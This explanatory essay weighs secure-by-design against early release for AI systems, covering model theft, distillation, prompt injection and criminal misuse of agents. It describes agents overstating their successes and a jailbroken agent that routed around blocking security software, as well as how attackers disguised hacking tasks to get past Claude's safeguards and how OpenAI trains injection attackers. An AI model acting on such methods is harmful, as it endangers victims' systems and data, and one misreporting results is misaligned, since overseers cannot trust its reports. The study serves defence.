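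Binance did not say what the AI tool was or how the attackers used it to take over the laptops, according to Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* (the title's larger figure appears to be in Australian dollars). If the tool could reach computers that the compromised employee could not, it probably served as a confused deputy. If the employee already had that access, the attackers were using stolen privileges and the tool may only have made the attack easier. The attackers could have manipulated a language model inside the tool, but the published account does not show that they did.

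Ori Segal, the chief executive of the security firm Cybore, considers the victim's own AI tool the only new element in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal listed the other elements as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," Segal said. This fits Binance's account. The AI tool may still not have been essential, because attackers were moving from one employee's computer to the next long before companies had such tools. Outsiders cannot tell whether the theft would have failed without the tool until Binance says what it could do.

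Binance blamed "0-day malware" for the infection, a term suggesting that no defender could have known about it. The vulnerability analyst Will Dormann rejected the term, arguing that two employees had run malicious software and the company's protection had failed to spot it. The dispute matters less if the company assumes that some malware will always get through. Segal advises running a stranger's code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra called for tighter limits on employees' permissions and on what they can download and run on company laptops.

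Binance had left those limits loose in several places. An engineer could run unknown code on a work computer, another engineer's laptop stored a token that could deploy software to the wallet infrastructure, and an internal AI tool provided a way to reach colleagues' machines. Each arrangement probably saved time. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) lists the repairs, which include rebuilding the wallet system, the internal AI tools and the access controls.

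### Theft of the model

Attackers can also steal the model itself, either by copying its weights or by querying it until they can build a close copy.

Attackers who copy a model's weights can run the model, retrain it to drop its safeguards, and study its inner workings to find attacks that also work on the original. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, describes 38 distinct ways an attacker might obtain the weights. Weights can also leak without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. A week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta lost control over who could use the models and had no way to regain it, since people could keep copying the weights.

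Meta's controls failed after the weights were downloaded, because the company checked who received them but could not control what recipients did with them. It could have let researchers query the models on its own servers, but that would have ruled out much of the research they wanted to do. A developer that keeps its weights private faces a similar but less severe choice each time it gives another employee, contractor or data centre access to the file.

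Reconstruction needs only the access that any customer has. For a simple model it is a matter of school algebra, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Take a spam filter that measures three features of an email, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and returns a probability p that the email is spam. If the filter uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then

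ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

The attacker chooses the features and sees p, which leaves four unknowns, the three weights and b. Four well-chosen queries give four equations, and solving them gives the attacker the whole filter. The decision to return exact probabilities makes the filter easier to steal, because an answer of only "spam" or "not spam" would reveal much less with each query.

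A large language model has billions of weights and no such simple formula, but the same idea works on its last layer. This layer turns a list of, say, 2,048 numbers into a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens the model might produce next. The scores can therefore vary in only 2,048 independent ways. An attacker who collects enough sets of scores can count those ways to find the model's width, and can then work out the last layer up to a mathematical transformation.

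In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reported stealing one layer from each of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. The service showed customers the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let them raise or lower the chances of any token. The researchers could therefore raise each token in turn until its probability was shown, then work out its original score. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them. The stolen layer is a small part of a model and could not be run on its own.

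Companies that want a rival's abilities can use a more practical method called *distillation*. They send the rival's model a very large number of questions and train their own model on the answers. The new model has different weights but may copy much of the original's skill. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic based the accusation on its own analysis of its traffic, and it has a commercial interest in the matter.

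Distillation is harder to design against than the theft of a model file. Developers can hide output probabilities, limit how much each account can ask, and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. But they still have to give customers the answers they pay for, and a competitor could use any useful answer as a training example.

### Misuse by a user

People who misuse a system already have an account or their own copy of the model, but they still need the model to accept a harmful task.

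*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes suspicious activity that the company noticed in mid-September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had connected Claude Code to common hacking tools and directed it at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attacks succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic did not name the victims but said the attackers had obtained credentials and private data.

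The operators got past Claude's safeguards by disguising the attack. They gave Claude small technical tasks that each looked harmless without the wider purpose, and they told it that it was working for a legitimate security firm on a defensive test. Real security firms make the same requests, so a model that refused them all would be useless to defenders.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down, sometimes claiming to have found passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. Anthropic closed the accounts and alerted organisations that the attackers had targeted. Anthropic could do this because the attackers used Claude through its own service, where it could see their requests.

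The operator behind Operation Snowball chose a model with weaker defences. Malbear Labs, a non-profit group that analyses malicious software, published its findings about the campaign on 8 November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. A jailbreak prompt of about 78,000 characters told the model to treat any refusal as a malfunction. Malbear found no refusals in more than 70 session transcripts.

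The operator chose a range of network addresses to attack, put three machines off limits and otherwise sent messages as short as "Go on". When security software blocked one of the agent's attempts, the agent changed its approach without being told, and when the software blocked a tool for carrying hidden traffic, the agent wrote a replacement. Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, told Metro that the setup also treated the campaign as a game, according to the Romanian news outlet Știrile ProTV. The agent awarded itself up to 50 points for reaching a server and 2,000 for getting into the security platform, and it had collected 3,725 points when Pham found it. Pham stressed that the agent had done what its operator set it up to do and had not gone rogue.

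The amount stolen is uncertain. The transcripts showed the agent extracting dozens of sets of credentials, private keys and a healthcare organisation's directory of users and computers. The agent also reported reaching billing records and millions of patient records. Malbear did not say whether it had checked those reports with the victims, what had left their networks, or whether the agent had breached all 13 organisations. Știrile ProTV presented the 13 breaches as fact, which goes beyond the evidence in Infosecurity's account. AI agents sometimes overstate their successes, as Claude did in 2025, so the agent's own reports are weak evidence until a victim confirms them.

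Known hacking techniques were enough for the agent to get in. It entered the telecommunications company through a flaw in Cisco software that Cisco had fixed in August, then used flaws from 2020 and 2013. According to the agent, the patient database still had its default password. Prompt updates and a changed password would have blocked much of this attack, whether a person or an agent carried it out.

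Chinese hackers commonly use DeepSeek. Charles Li of the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, attributed this to its combination of reasonable ability and "very low cyber guardrails". Other researchers in the article cited its low running costs and ease of customisation. TeamT5 found that state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. Some hackers also use stricter models. One group used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems, and a Chinese seller of hacking software consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

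For a provider, the important design decisions are how much it relies on the model to refuse, and whether it can see and stop what users do across many separate requests. If it publishes the weights, it can't see or stop what people do with the model on their own machines. Publishing also lets smaller companies and independent researchers use and examine the model without the provider's permission. In the Snowball case, outsiders learned of the campaign because the operator had left the agent's working directory open on the internet, where Malbear found it during a routine search.

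The table sets out where each route succeeds and which design decision matters most.

| Route | Point of failure | Relevant design decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The model follows a stranger's text as if it came from the user | Putting outside email and confidential files in the same prompt |
| Poisoned training data | Training ties a rare trigger to the attacker's chosen behaviour | Learning from public text or messages without checking and recording their origin |
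| Compromised components | A developer's machine runs an altered package or settings file | Trusting new package versions and project settings on arrival |
| Borrowed or stolen privileges | The system uses valid access on behalf of the wrong person | Giving tools, laptops and tokens more access than their tasks need |
| Theft of the model | The weights leave the developer's control, or the answers reveal enough to imitate the model | Handing out copies of the weights, returning detailed scores, or allowing mass querying |
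| Misuse by a user | The model accepts a harmful task, often in harmless-looking pieces | Relying on refusals without monitoring use across requests |

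## The case for settling security at the design stage

Before any attacker appeared, Microsoft had let strangers' email into the same prompt as confidential files, and Meta had sent its weights to people whose computers it did not control. The agencies that wrote the 2023 guidelines believe that early decisions like these largely determine how secure an AI system can be. None of their documents gives the whole argument in order. Pieced together from the guidelines, a speech and the agencies' general principles for software, it runs as follows:

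1. The choice of model, the access it gets and the components around it settle most of what an attacker can later do.
2. Changing those choices once a product is in use means redesigning it, which costs more than choosing well at the start.
3. Users cannot see the maker's choices, and few could correct them.
4. Market pressure favours features, speed and low prices, so security loses unless it is a requirement.
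5. Makers should therefore treat security as a requirement from the first design decision, and answer for the result.

The guidelines give examples of early choices that constrain later ones. A firm building an email assistant can train its own model, adapt an existing one, or rent one from another company. If it rents, a thief who breaks into its servers will find no model weights to steal, but its customers' email will pass through a supplier whose security the firm has to check. If it runs an open-weight model itself, the email stays in-house, but attackers can download the same model and practise attacks on it. An even earlier choice is whether to use an agent at all. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that organisations consider dropping a low-value process instead of automating it.

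"Most" in the first premise may be too strong, since Microsoft could close most of the gaps behind EchoLeak after release. But such repairs don't separate strangers' mail from confidential files, and as long as both are in the same prompt, an attacker can look for another gap.

The UK NCSC and its partners write that investing early will "prevent costly redesigns later", but they give no figures. The problem may be worse with AI. Lindy Cameron, who ran the NCSC at the time, said in a comment published by SecurityInformed that the scale and complexity of the models would make it much more difficult to retrofit security if developers neglected the basic principles early on.

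The third premise is easy to accept for an individual. An employee who uses an email assistant sees a text box and an answer, but not which messages went into the prompt or which web addresses the assistant may contact. The company that bought the assistant may know little more, especially if the seller rents the model from someone else. But in an October 2023 revision of their general software principles, which the Australian Signals Directorate's *Overview* reproduces, the agencies urge companies to ask suppliers hard questions and so create a "secure by demand" culture. That advice makes sense only if some buyers can judge the answers, which is probably true of a bank with its own security department but probably not of a dental practice.

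The agencies base the claim about market pressure mainly on experience. The guidelines say that security often comes second when development moves fast. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a blog post for CISA, Lai and Spring expect the rush to adopt AI to push developers towards shortcuts. Neither document provides data to support these points.

The agencies' conclusion follows from these premises only if responsibility belongs with whoever can do most to prevent the harm. The October principles state this assumption openly, placing responsibility "upstream, with the manufacturers" because it is most likely to prevent a breach there. A manufacturer could reply that it has no control over a customer who connects an agent to every mailbox in the company. The guidelines partly allow for this by asking providers to tell users clearly which parts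 of security are the users' own responsibility.

### The slogan and the text

Cameron (2023) made the case publicly in a June speech, *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*, five months before the guidelines appeared. Cameron compared the growth of AI with that of the internet in the 1990s, when the common assumption was that people online would behave responsibly and few worried about building security in. Attackers still exploit some weaknesses that date from those years. With AI, Cameron warned, "We cannot rely on our ability to retro-fit security into the technology". The comparison is good evidence that early flaws can last for decades, but weaker evidence that the internet's builders chose badly, because Cameron did not consider what users would have lost with a slower and more secure internet.

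Jen Easterly went further when the guidelines came out that November. In a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal, she said the guidelines affirmed that AI should not just be about "cool features", getting to market quickly or competing to drive down costs. She said the countries had agreed that security is "the most important thing that needs to be done at the design phase".

The guidelines present security as one of several design requirements, without ranking it first. They ask providers to design for security "as well as functionality and performance", and to consider threats "alongside" functionality, user experience, performance, oversight and legal requirements, among other things. Choosing a model likewise involves "balancing a range of requirements". The guidelines acknowledge that secure design takes "significant resources" throughout a system's life. They describe technical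 debt as "not inherently bad", provided developers manage it from the earliest stages.

CISA's own staff were more concerned about technical debt. Lai and Spring call AI the "high interest credit card" of technical debt, a phrase from the title of a Google research paper that the guidelines also cite, and therefore consider shortcuts particularly dangerous in AI.

The written source for Easterly's ranking of security is advice for software in general. In April 2023, CISA and its partners urged makers to treat security as "a critical prerequisite to features and speed to market". The AI guidelines tell providers to follow those principles, so they include the stronger demand by reference. Easterly's prepared statement for the launch, in the UK NCSC's press release, praised AI that is "secure by design" but did not rank security against anything.

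The difference matters most when a feature is both useful and dangerous. Suppose the makers of the email assistant want it to use the whole mailbox, including messages from strangers, to answer questions. They know that a stranger could hide instructions in a message, and they have no reliable way to make the model ignore them. If security comes first, they leave the feature out until they find one. If security is one consideration among several, they can document the threat, restrict what the assistant may do, warn customers about the remaining risk, and ship. The text that the eighteen countries endorsed permits the second course. A critic who fears that the guidelines would keep such products off the market is therefore objecting to what Easterly said in the interview, not to the guidelines.

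The four premises support the text more strongly than they support the slogan. They give developers good reason to think about attackers before making choices that are hard to reverse, but they don't show that security should always come before usefulness, since an email assistant that reads no email would be very secure but useless.

But according to the fourth premise, makers sacrifice security when it is only one of several things they want, and the guidelines still present it as one of several things to consider. A firm racing a competitor can follow the advice, weigh the threat against the launch date, and choose the launch date every time.

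Under the guidelines, providers should treat AI security risks as "critical" where a breach could cause physical damage, serious loss of business, a leak of confidential information or legal trouble. That would cover almost any assistant with access to company email. But the agencies don't define "critical" or tell providers to hold back a product with a critical risk they cannot remove.

### Where the idea comes from

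The guidelines offer little evidence that security is hard to add later, but the US Air Force had collected such evidence half a century earlier. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, each able to reach only the information they were cleared for. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that a panel of specialists thought no commercially available system could do this safely. The designers of these systems had assumed friendly users, so the controls were there to contain accidents. The panel saw "little chance" of retrofitting security into a system unless engineers had designed it in from the start. Without an overall model of what the system had to prevent, engineers could not tell where controls were missing.

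The Air Force also had "tiger teams", the forerunners of today's red teams, who tried to break into systems so that the makers could repair the flaws they found. Anderson's panel questioned how much these attempts could reveal about a system's security, because a failed break-in shows only that this particular team found no flaws, not that there are none. This worry was still theoretical in 1972, because no tiger team was known to have failed.

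Roger Schell, the officer who managed the study, later described several of these break-ins in *Computer Security* (Schell, 1979). In one case, an intelligence organisation had put great effort into fixing an operating system called GCOS, but the tiger team easily got round the fixes and could also reach classified information on other computers in the same network. The military then chose basically the same system for a major command centre, and the system's supporters assured users that it would be secure because the contract required it. The team found so many deep flaws that the evaluators judged the computer "not only insecure but insecurable".

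That second case supports the agencies' argument that later repairs can't fix a bad foundation. It also complicates their argument, because it shows that requiring security achieves nothing if nobody checks whether the underlying system can meet the requirement.

Another system, Multics, had the best security design Schell's team had encountered, and the team broke into it too. Multics checked whether a user was allowed to make a request and then carried it out, but the user could change the request between the two steps. An engineer had created this gap by taking a shortcut to make the system faster. The manufacturer fixed every implementation flaw the team had reported, but the fixes introduced a new flaw, which the team used to break in again.

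Schell called the practice of penetrating and patching an unbalanced contest, since the defender has to find every hole and the attacker needs only one. The alternative was a *security kernel*, a small set of programs that every other program must go through to reach stored information. Its designers write the access rules as a mathematical model and prove that no program outside the kernel can get around them, even with an attack the designers never thought of. Only the kernel has to be correct, so the rest of the software can contain bugs or even traps that an enemy planted.

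Schell had an interest in this conclusion, since the Air Force had just cancelled its kernel programme and he wrote the article to urge it to reconsider. Because he also had a part in Anderson's report, the article is not independent support for it. The individual cases are still hard to dismiss, and Multics counts against the thesis, because its careful design did not keep the intruders out.

Meanwhile, Saltzer and Schroeder, two computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had drawn on the experience of the period to propose eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). These include least privilege and *fail-safe defaults*, which means that a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Refusing by default makes programmers' mistakes easier to notice, because a mistake usually locks out someone who should have access, and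 that person complains. If the system permits by default, a mistake lets in someone who should not have access, and in normal use nobody notices. This is a better argument for the agencies' third premise than their own. Security flaws stay hidden from users partly because a flawed product works normally until somebody attacks it.

Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged the limits of their principles, writing that no complete method existed for building large general-purpose systems without security flaws. They attributed the difficulty to the need to prevent every unauthorised action. Showing that a system never does something is much harder than showing that it can do something.

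Some of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles have lasted better than others. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, a set of slides for a university course on computer security, reprints the original page. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, reports that least privilege has become a staple of security practice, while simplicity has "failed to thrive". Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms small enough for a person to inspect line by line. A language model with billions of weights is nowhere near that small, so a developer who relies on the model itself for protection has abandoned the principle of simplicity.

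In January 2002 Microsoft, then the most powerful software company, adopted the idea as policy. Bill Gates told all staff that, when they faced a choice between adding features and resolving security problems, "we need to choose security". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo with a sour introduction. Gates had cited a change to the Outlook email program as a good example, and The Register replied that Microsoft had needed years of public humiliation to stop Outlook from launching malicious attachments automatically.

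The memo led to the Security Development Lifecycle, a company-wide process for catching security problems early. According to Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at 10*, the aim was to avoid retrofitting security at the end of development. This is the company's own anniversary account, so it is better evidence of what Microsoft intended than of what it achieved. Gates gave a commercial reason for the change, writing that great features "won't matter unless customers trust our software". The market did eventually push Microsoft towards security, but only after a run of highly publicised viruses. In January 2025, 23 years after the memo, researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw that again allowed a stranger's email to turn a Microsoft office product against its user.

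The general principles that CISA and its partners published in 2023 extend the same policy to the whole industry. They repeat almost exactly one of Schell's complaints, that makers fix one flaw in how a product handles input and attackers then find other paths through the code that the fix did not reach. The agencies want makers to remove the whole class of flaw at its root, and they say that the necessary investment cannot be "bolted on" later. But the October revision also accepts that existing products can become secure by design "over multiple iterations". Microsoft was also working on existing products, since Windows and Outlook were already in use when Gates wrote. The evidence fits a more modest claim, that adding security late is slow, expensive and prone to new mistakes, and that for some systems it fails altogether.

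### From ordinary software to AI

All of this experience comes from software that people wrote line by line. Lai and Spring see little difficulty in applying it to AI, which they describe as "a type of software system". They concede that some attacks are specific to AI, such as altered images that a vision system misreads, but argue that these matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker can also change a model's outputs by breaking into the computer that runs it.

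This is sensible advice for many systems. The worms of 2026 reached coding assistants through infected packages and settings files, without having to deceive a model. The advice fits an email assistant less well. EchoLeak required one email and no break-in, so for a product that reads strangers' messages, an AI-specific attack may well be the easiest one available. The maker can't put off defending against it until all the other security work is done.

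A deeper difficulty is that a model learns its behaviour in training instead of following rules its developers wrote. Cameron acknowledged in the 2023 speech that even the creators of large language models don't fully know what happens inside them. Schell's kernel depended on exact rules, such as which clearance a person needs to read a given file. An exact rule for which sentences in an email a model should act on is much harder to write, and proving that a trained model obeys it is harder still. Developers therefore have to rely on testing the trained model, which has the same problem as tiger teams. If a model resists every injection the testers try, they have learned only that those injections fail, and others might still work.

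Cameron treats this opacity as a reason to start early, but it is also a reason to doubt how much an early start can achieve. In the speech, Cameron calls on AI developers to "predict possible attacks" and find ways to limit them, but developers who can't fully predict what their model will do will struggle to predict what an attacker could make it do.

The design of an AI system also keeps changing after release. The maker retrains the model, rewords its standing instructions or connects a new tool. If the firm rents its model, the supplier may replace it. Any of these changes can undo a property that the designers had tested.

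The agencies' guidelines make security a core requirement throughout a system's life, not only at the design stage. Under the guidelines, providers should regularly reassess their choice of model as research advances and the threats change. They should also treat major updates "like new versions" and give customers preview access so that they can try a changed model before they depend on it. The agencies took the same approach to agents three years later. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents in small steps, keep them to low-risk tasks and monitor them continuously.

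This answers the objection, but it broadens "the design stage" to cover any decision that changes what the system can do or how it behaves, whether the maker takes it before launch or two years after. Easterly's "design phase" sounds like something a company finishes, and a manager who read it that way would miss half of the advice.

The reply also leaves gaps. The guidelines let the provider decide which updates count as major. A provider could easily class one reworded sentence in an assistant's standing instructions as minor, though it could matter more than a complete rewrite of the assistant's calendar tool. An agent with long-term memory can also change without any update. The procurement agent that stores a false note about a supplier's bank account, for example, behaves differently afterwards, although its maker has released nothing new to test.

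Some early decisions survive these changes. A firm could replace the model in its email assistant three times and keep the rule that the part that reads strangers' messages cannot send messages. Ordinary code enforces that rule, so engineers can inspect it in the way Schell, Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, and it applies to each new model. The agencies' argument is strongest for decisions about what a system may read, reach and do. It is much weaker for the model's own resistance to manipulation, which the maker has to measure again after every change.

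## The case for releasing early and hardening in use

A developer who has to measure a model's resistance to manipulation after every change can never finish testing it. Some developers conclude that they should release AI systems early, to few users or with few powers at first, and strengthen them as they learn from real attacks. OpenAI calls this *iterative deployment*. In an early defence of the policy, OpenAI argued that people need time to adjust to increasingly capable AI and should have a say in how it develops. Supporters also argue that early release makes systems more secure, because developers learn things from it that they can't find out in a laboratory.

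### Learning from real use

OpenAI initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. According to its March 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company at the time expected AI to leap from toy problems to world-changing ability, and thought the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. Developers can then learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

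This reasoning holds if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. If a model can do far more than its predecessor, experience with the old model is a poor guide to attacks on the new one, and the first users are harmed while developers learn what those attacks are.

Anthropic made a similar argument in August 2025, when it began testing an extension that lets its model Claude act inside the Chrome browser. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted the company as saying that internal tests cannot reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit, or the way malicious content appears in practice.

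OpenAI's experience with prompt injection gives this some support. Early attacks could be as crude as adding an instruction for AI agents to a Wikipedia article. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks looked more like *social engineering*, the tricks that con artists use on people. One email that outside researchers reported in 2025 posed as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and succeeded in half of the test attempts. Filters that sort text into malicious and harmless usually miss such messages, as Microsoft's classifier did with EchoLeak. OpenAI concluded that it also had to limit the damage an agent could do once an attacker had fooled it. ChatGPT now checks whether the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either asks the user or blocks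 the transfer.

The company might not have learned this from its own tests alone. But the example came from researchers, who could also have supplied it during a small preview.

### The hardening loop

The most detailed account of hardening a product in use is OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Atlas is a browser with an agent that views web pages, clicks and types for the user. OpenAI describes a loop that begins with an automated attacker, a language model it trained to write prompt injections using *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that succeed.

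The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which predicts how the browser agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft and repeats the process several times before finalizing it. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter.

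OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that currently work, so it learns to ignore the planted instructions and carry on with the user's task. Engineers also check the records for gaps outside the model and adjust the monitoring, standing instructions and other safeguards around it. OpenAI ships the new version to every Atlas user, and the search for attacks starts again. If the company sees outsiders using a new technique, it can add it to the loop.

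OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of outsiders because it has large computing resources and its own attacker can read the agent's reasoning, which the company hides from customers.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a stronger attacker, this time trained together with a varied group of defending models. Each practice scenario specified what the attacker could control, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counted as success. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and for completing their original task. As they improved, the attacker had to find new kinds of attack. An early version found that models often obeyed planted text that imitated their own private reasoning. OpenAI used the finished attacker to train GPT-5.6, which it reports is much harder to hijack than earlier models.

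OpenAI can replace a hosted model without waiting for each customer to install anything, which is a real advantage over ordinary software. The telecommunications company in Operation Snowball, for example, was open to attack through a flaw that Cisco had already fixed. But when everyone uses the same model, an injection that works on one person's agent will probably work on many others until the fix arrives. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which also never go away entirely. The Decoder, a news site about AI, called the comparison misleading. One difference is that a con artist has to fool each victim individually, while the same weakness can exist in every copy of a model.

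The loop is also weaker evidence for early release than it first appears. The attacks that prompted the December update were found by OpenAI's own attacker, not by a criminal or a customer. The company could in principle have run that search before it launched Atlas, and it built GPT-Red partly to find flaws before wider deployment. OpenAI can reply that there is no obvious point at which to stop searching, because each new generation of models makes a more capable attacker. That is a good reason to keep searching after launch, but it doesn't justify launching before a thorough first search.

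### The cost of waiting

Supporters of early release also point to the benefits people miss while a product remains unreleased. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says slow adoption, especially in established organisations and in fields such as healthcare, is holding back AI's benefits, and calls for a "try-first" culture. The loss depends heavily on the product. Patients may die if a hospital waits six months for software that catches missed diagnoses, whereas the same delay to an agent that clears inboxes loses an office some working time.

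A cautious developer may also lose ground to less careful rivals. The White House expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards, and it warns that allies who can't get American AI will turn to competitors. This matters for security only if the leader's standards are better than its rivals'. Some evidence suggests they can be, since researchers say Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek partly for its weak guardrails. A delay by a stricter developer would not take DeepSeek away from them. But any company can make this argument about any competitor, and the agencies behind the 2023 guidelines see the same competition as one reason security is neglected.

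The argument about defenders is more persuasive. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find large numbers of serious software flaws. The company withheld it from general release and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to selected partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and warned that AI was likely to advance substantially within months, so defenders had to act immediately. Simon Willison, a software developer and independent commentator on AI, thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

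If attackers will soon have similar tools, keeping Mythos from everyone would have left defenders worse off. This supports giving early access to people who repair software, but it is no reason to release the model to the public on the same day.

### Innovation first in US policy

The US government has made speed its general policy but asks for security at the design stage for some uses. The Action Plan directs federal agencies to find and revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also endorses "secure-by-design, robust, and resilient AI systems" for all safety-critical and homeland security uses, and says those systems should detect shifts in performance and signs of attacks such as data poisoning.

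A separate section on promoting secure-by-design AI recommends two actions, both for government bodies. Defence officials are to keep refining their AI frameworks, and intelligence officials are to publish a standard for their own agencies. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the plan calls on industry to adopt secure-by-design standards, but the maker of an ordinary email assistant would have nothing new to do. So the White House accepted the agencies' argument where a system's failure could kill people or endanger the country, and left most other products to their makers' judgement.

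In 2026 the US government moved towards examining models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that the three companies would give the Commerce Department access to unreleased models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order tells officials to set a threshold of hacking ability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they and the government choose together. The order rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence.

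Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* says the emergence of models such as Mythos prompted the change. The government had earlier considered a 90-day review. The article also suggests that the scheme may be less voluntary than it looks, because a developer that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds. Outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding the tests are. Officials finalised the framework by the beginning of August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

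The order covers only the misuse part of the security problem, because its benchmark measures how well a model can attack other systems. An email assistant that can't hack anything would never reach the threshold, but it could still be very easy to hijack.

In late September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists internal controls during training and deployment, meant to keep models from breaking into technical systems. On 3 December, the White House said the signatories had committed to having minimum standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. American policy now includes more checks before release than it did in 2025, but developers still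 decide when to release their models.

### Harm that a later fix cannot undo

The main weakness of hardening in use is that a fix cannot undo earlier harm. A corrected browser agent may resist the next attack, but the old version may have already sent tax documents to a stranger. Many chatbot flaws produce only a bad answer, while an agent may have access to its user's email, files and bank login from the first day.

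Atlas users published working prompt injections soon after its launch in October 2025. Fortune (2025) described one that hid a "copy to clipboard" action in web page buttons, so an agent that clicked one could put an attacker's text on the user's clipboard. These were demonstrations, and nobody is known to have lost anything through them. But a criminal could have tried the same trick on people who had already given the agent access to their accounts.

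OpenAI replied that it had systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly, and features to limit the damage. In "logged-out mode" the agent works without the user's account credentials, and "Watch Mode" helps the user monitor it on sensitive sites. In December OpenAI still recommended logged-out mode for any task that did not need an account. It also advised users to read confirmation requests carefully and to avoid broad instructions, such as telling the agent to review their emails and do whatever is needed.

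The advice is sensible, but it leaves users to manage a risk that the agencies think users are poorly placed to judge. It also rules out some of the tasks that make agents attractive, such as clearing an inbox, which requires access to it. The exposure also continues after the launch period. OpenAI wrote in December that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that this raised the question of whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web.

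Developers can limit the number of people at risk by releasing in stages. Anthropic began the pilot of its Chrome extension with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan and promised to expand access as its safeguards improved. It later opened the extension to everyone on that plan and said the model's improved resistance to prompt injection had informed the decision. Two days before the pilot, Willison (2025) wrote that he expected the whole idea of such an extension to be "fatally flawed", but in June 2026 he described a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to get secrets out of an email assistant.

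A pilot of this kind means fewer victims if something goes wrong, although each participant who connects a real mailbox risks as much as any later customer. It will probably show more about how people use an agent than about how criminals will attack it, because 1,000 scattered users are a poor target. Serious attackers may wait until the product is popular, when a successful injection would earn them more.

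Staged release also needs a rule for when to stop. Fortune (2025) reported an objection from Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, that the company's 2025 statement leans towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In security, such evidence often arrives only with the first successful attack. OpenAI's statement partly addresses this by favouring action before risks fully materialise, and it allows for restricting a risky system to trusted users or releasing only the tools it develops. Anthropic's handling of Mythos shows that a developer can hold a model back before anyone has misused it. But Anthropic did so by choice, and a competitor with the same model could have chosen differently.

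A developer cannot correct a copy of its model that someone else controls. Meta, for example, could not recall LLaMA after the weights reached 4chan. Someone who steals a model can also practise on the copy before attacking the hosted version. Private practice has already proved useful to GPT-Red, which refined its attacks on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then used them on the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

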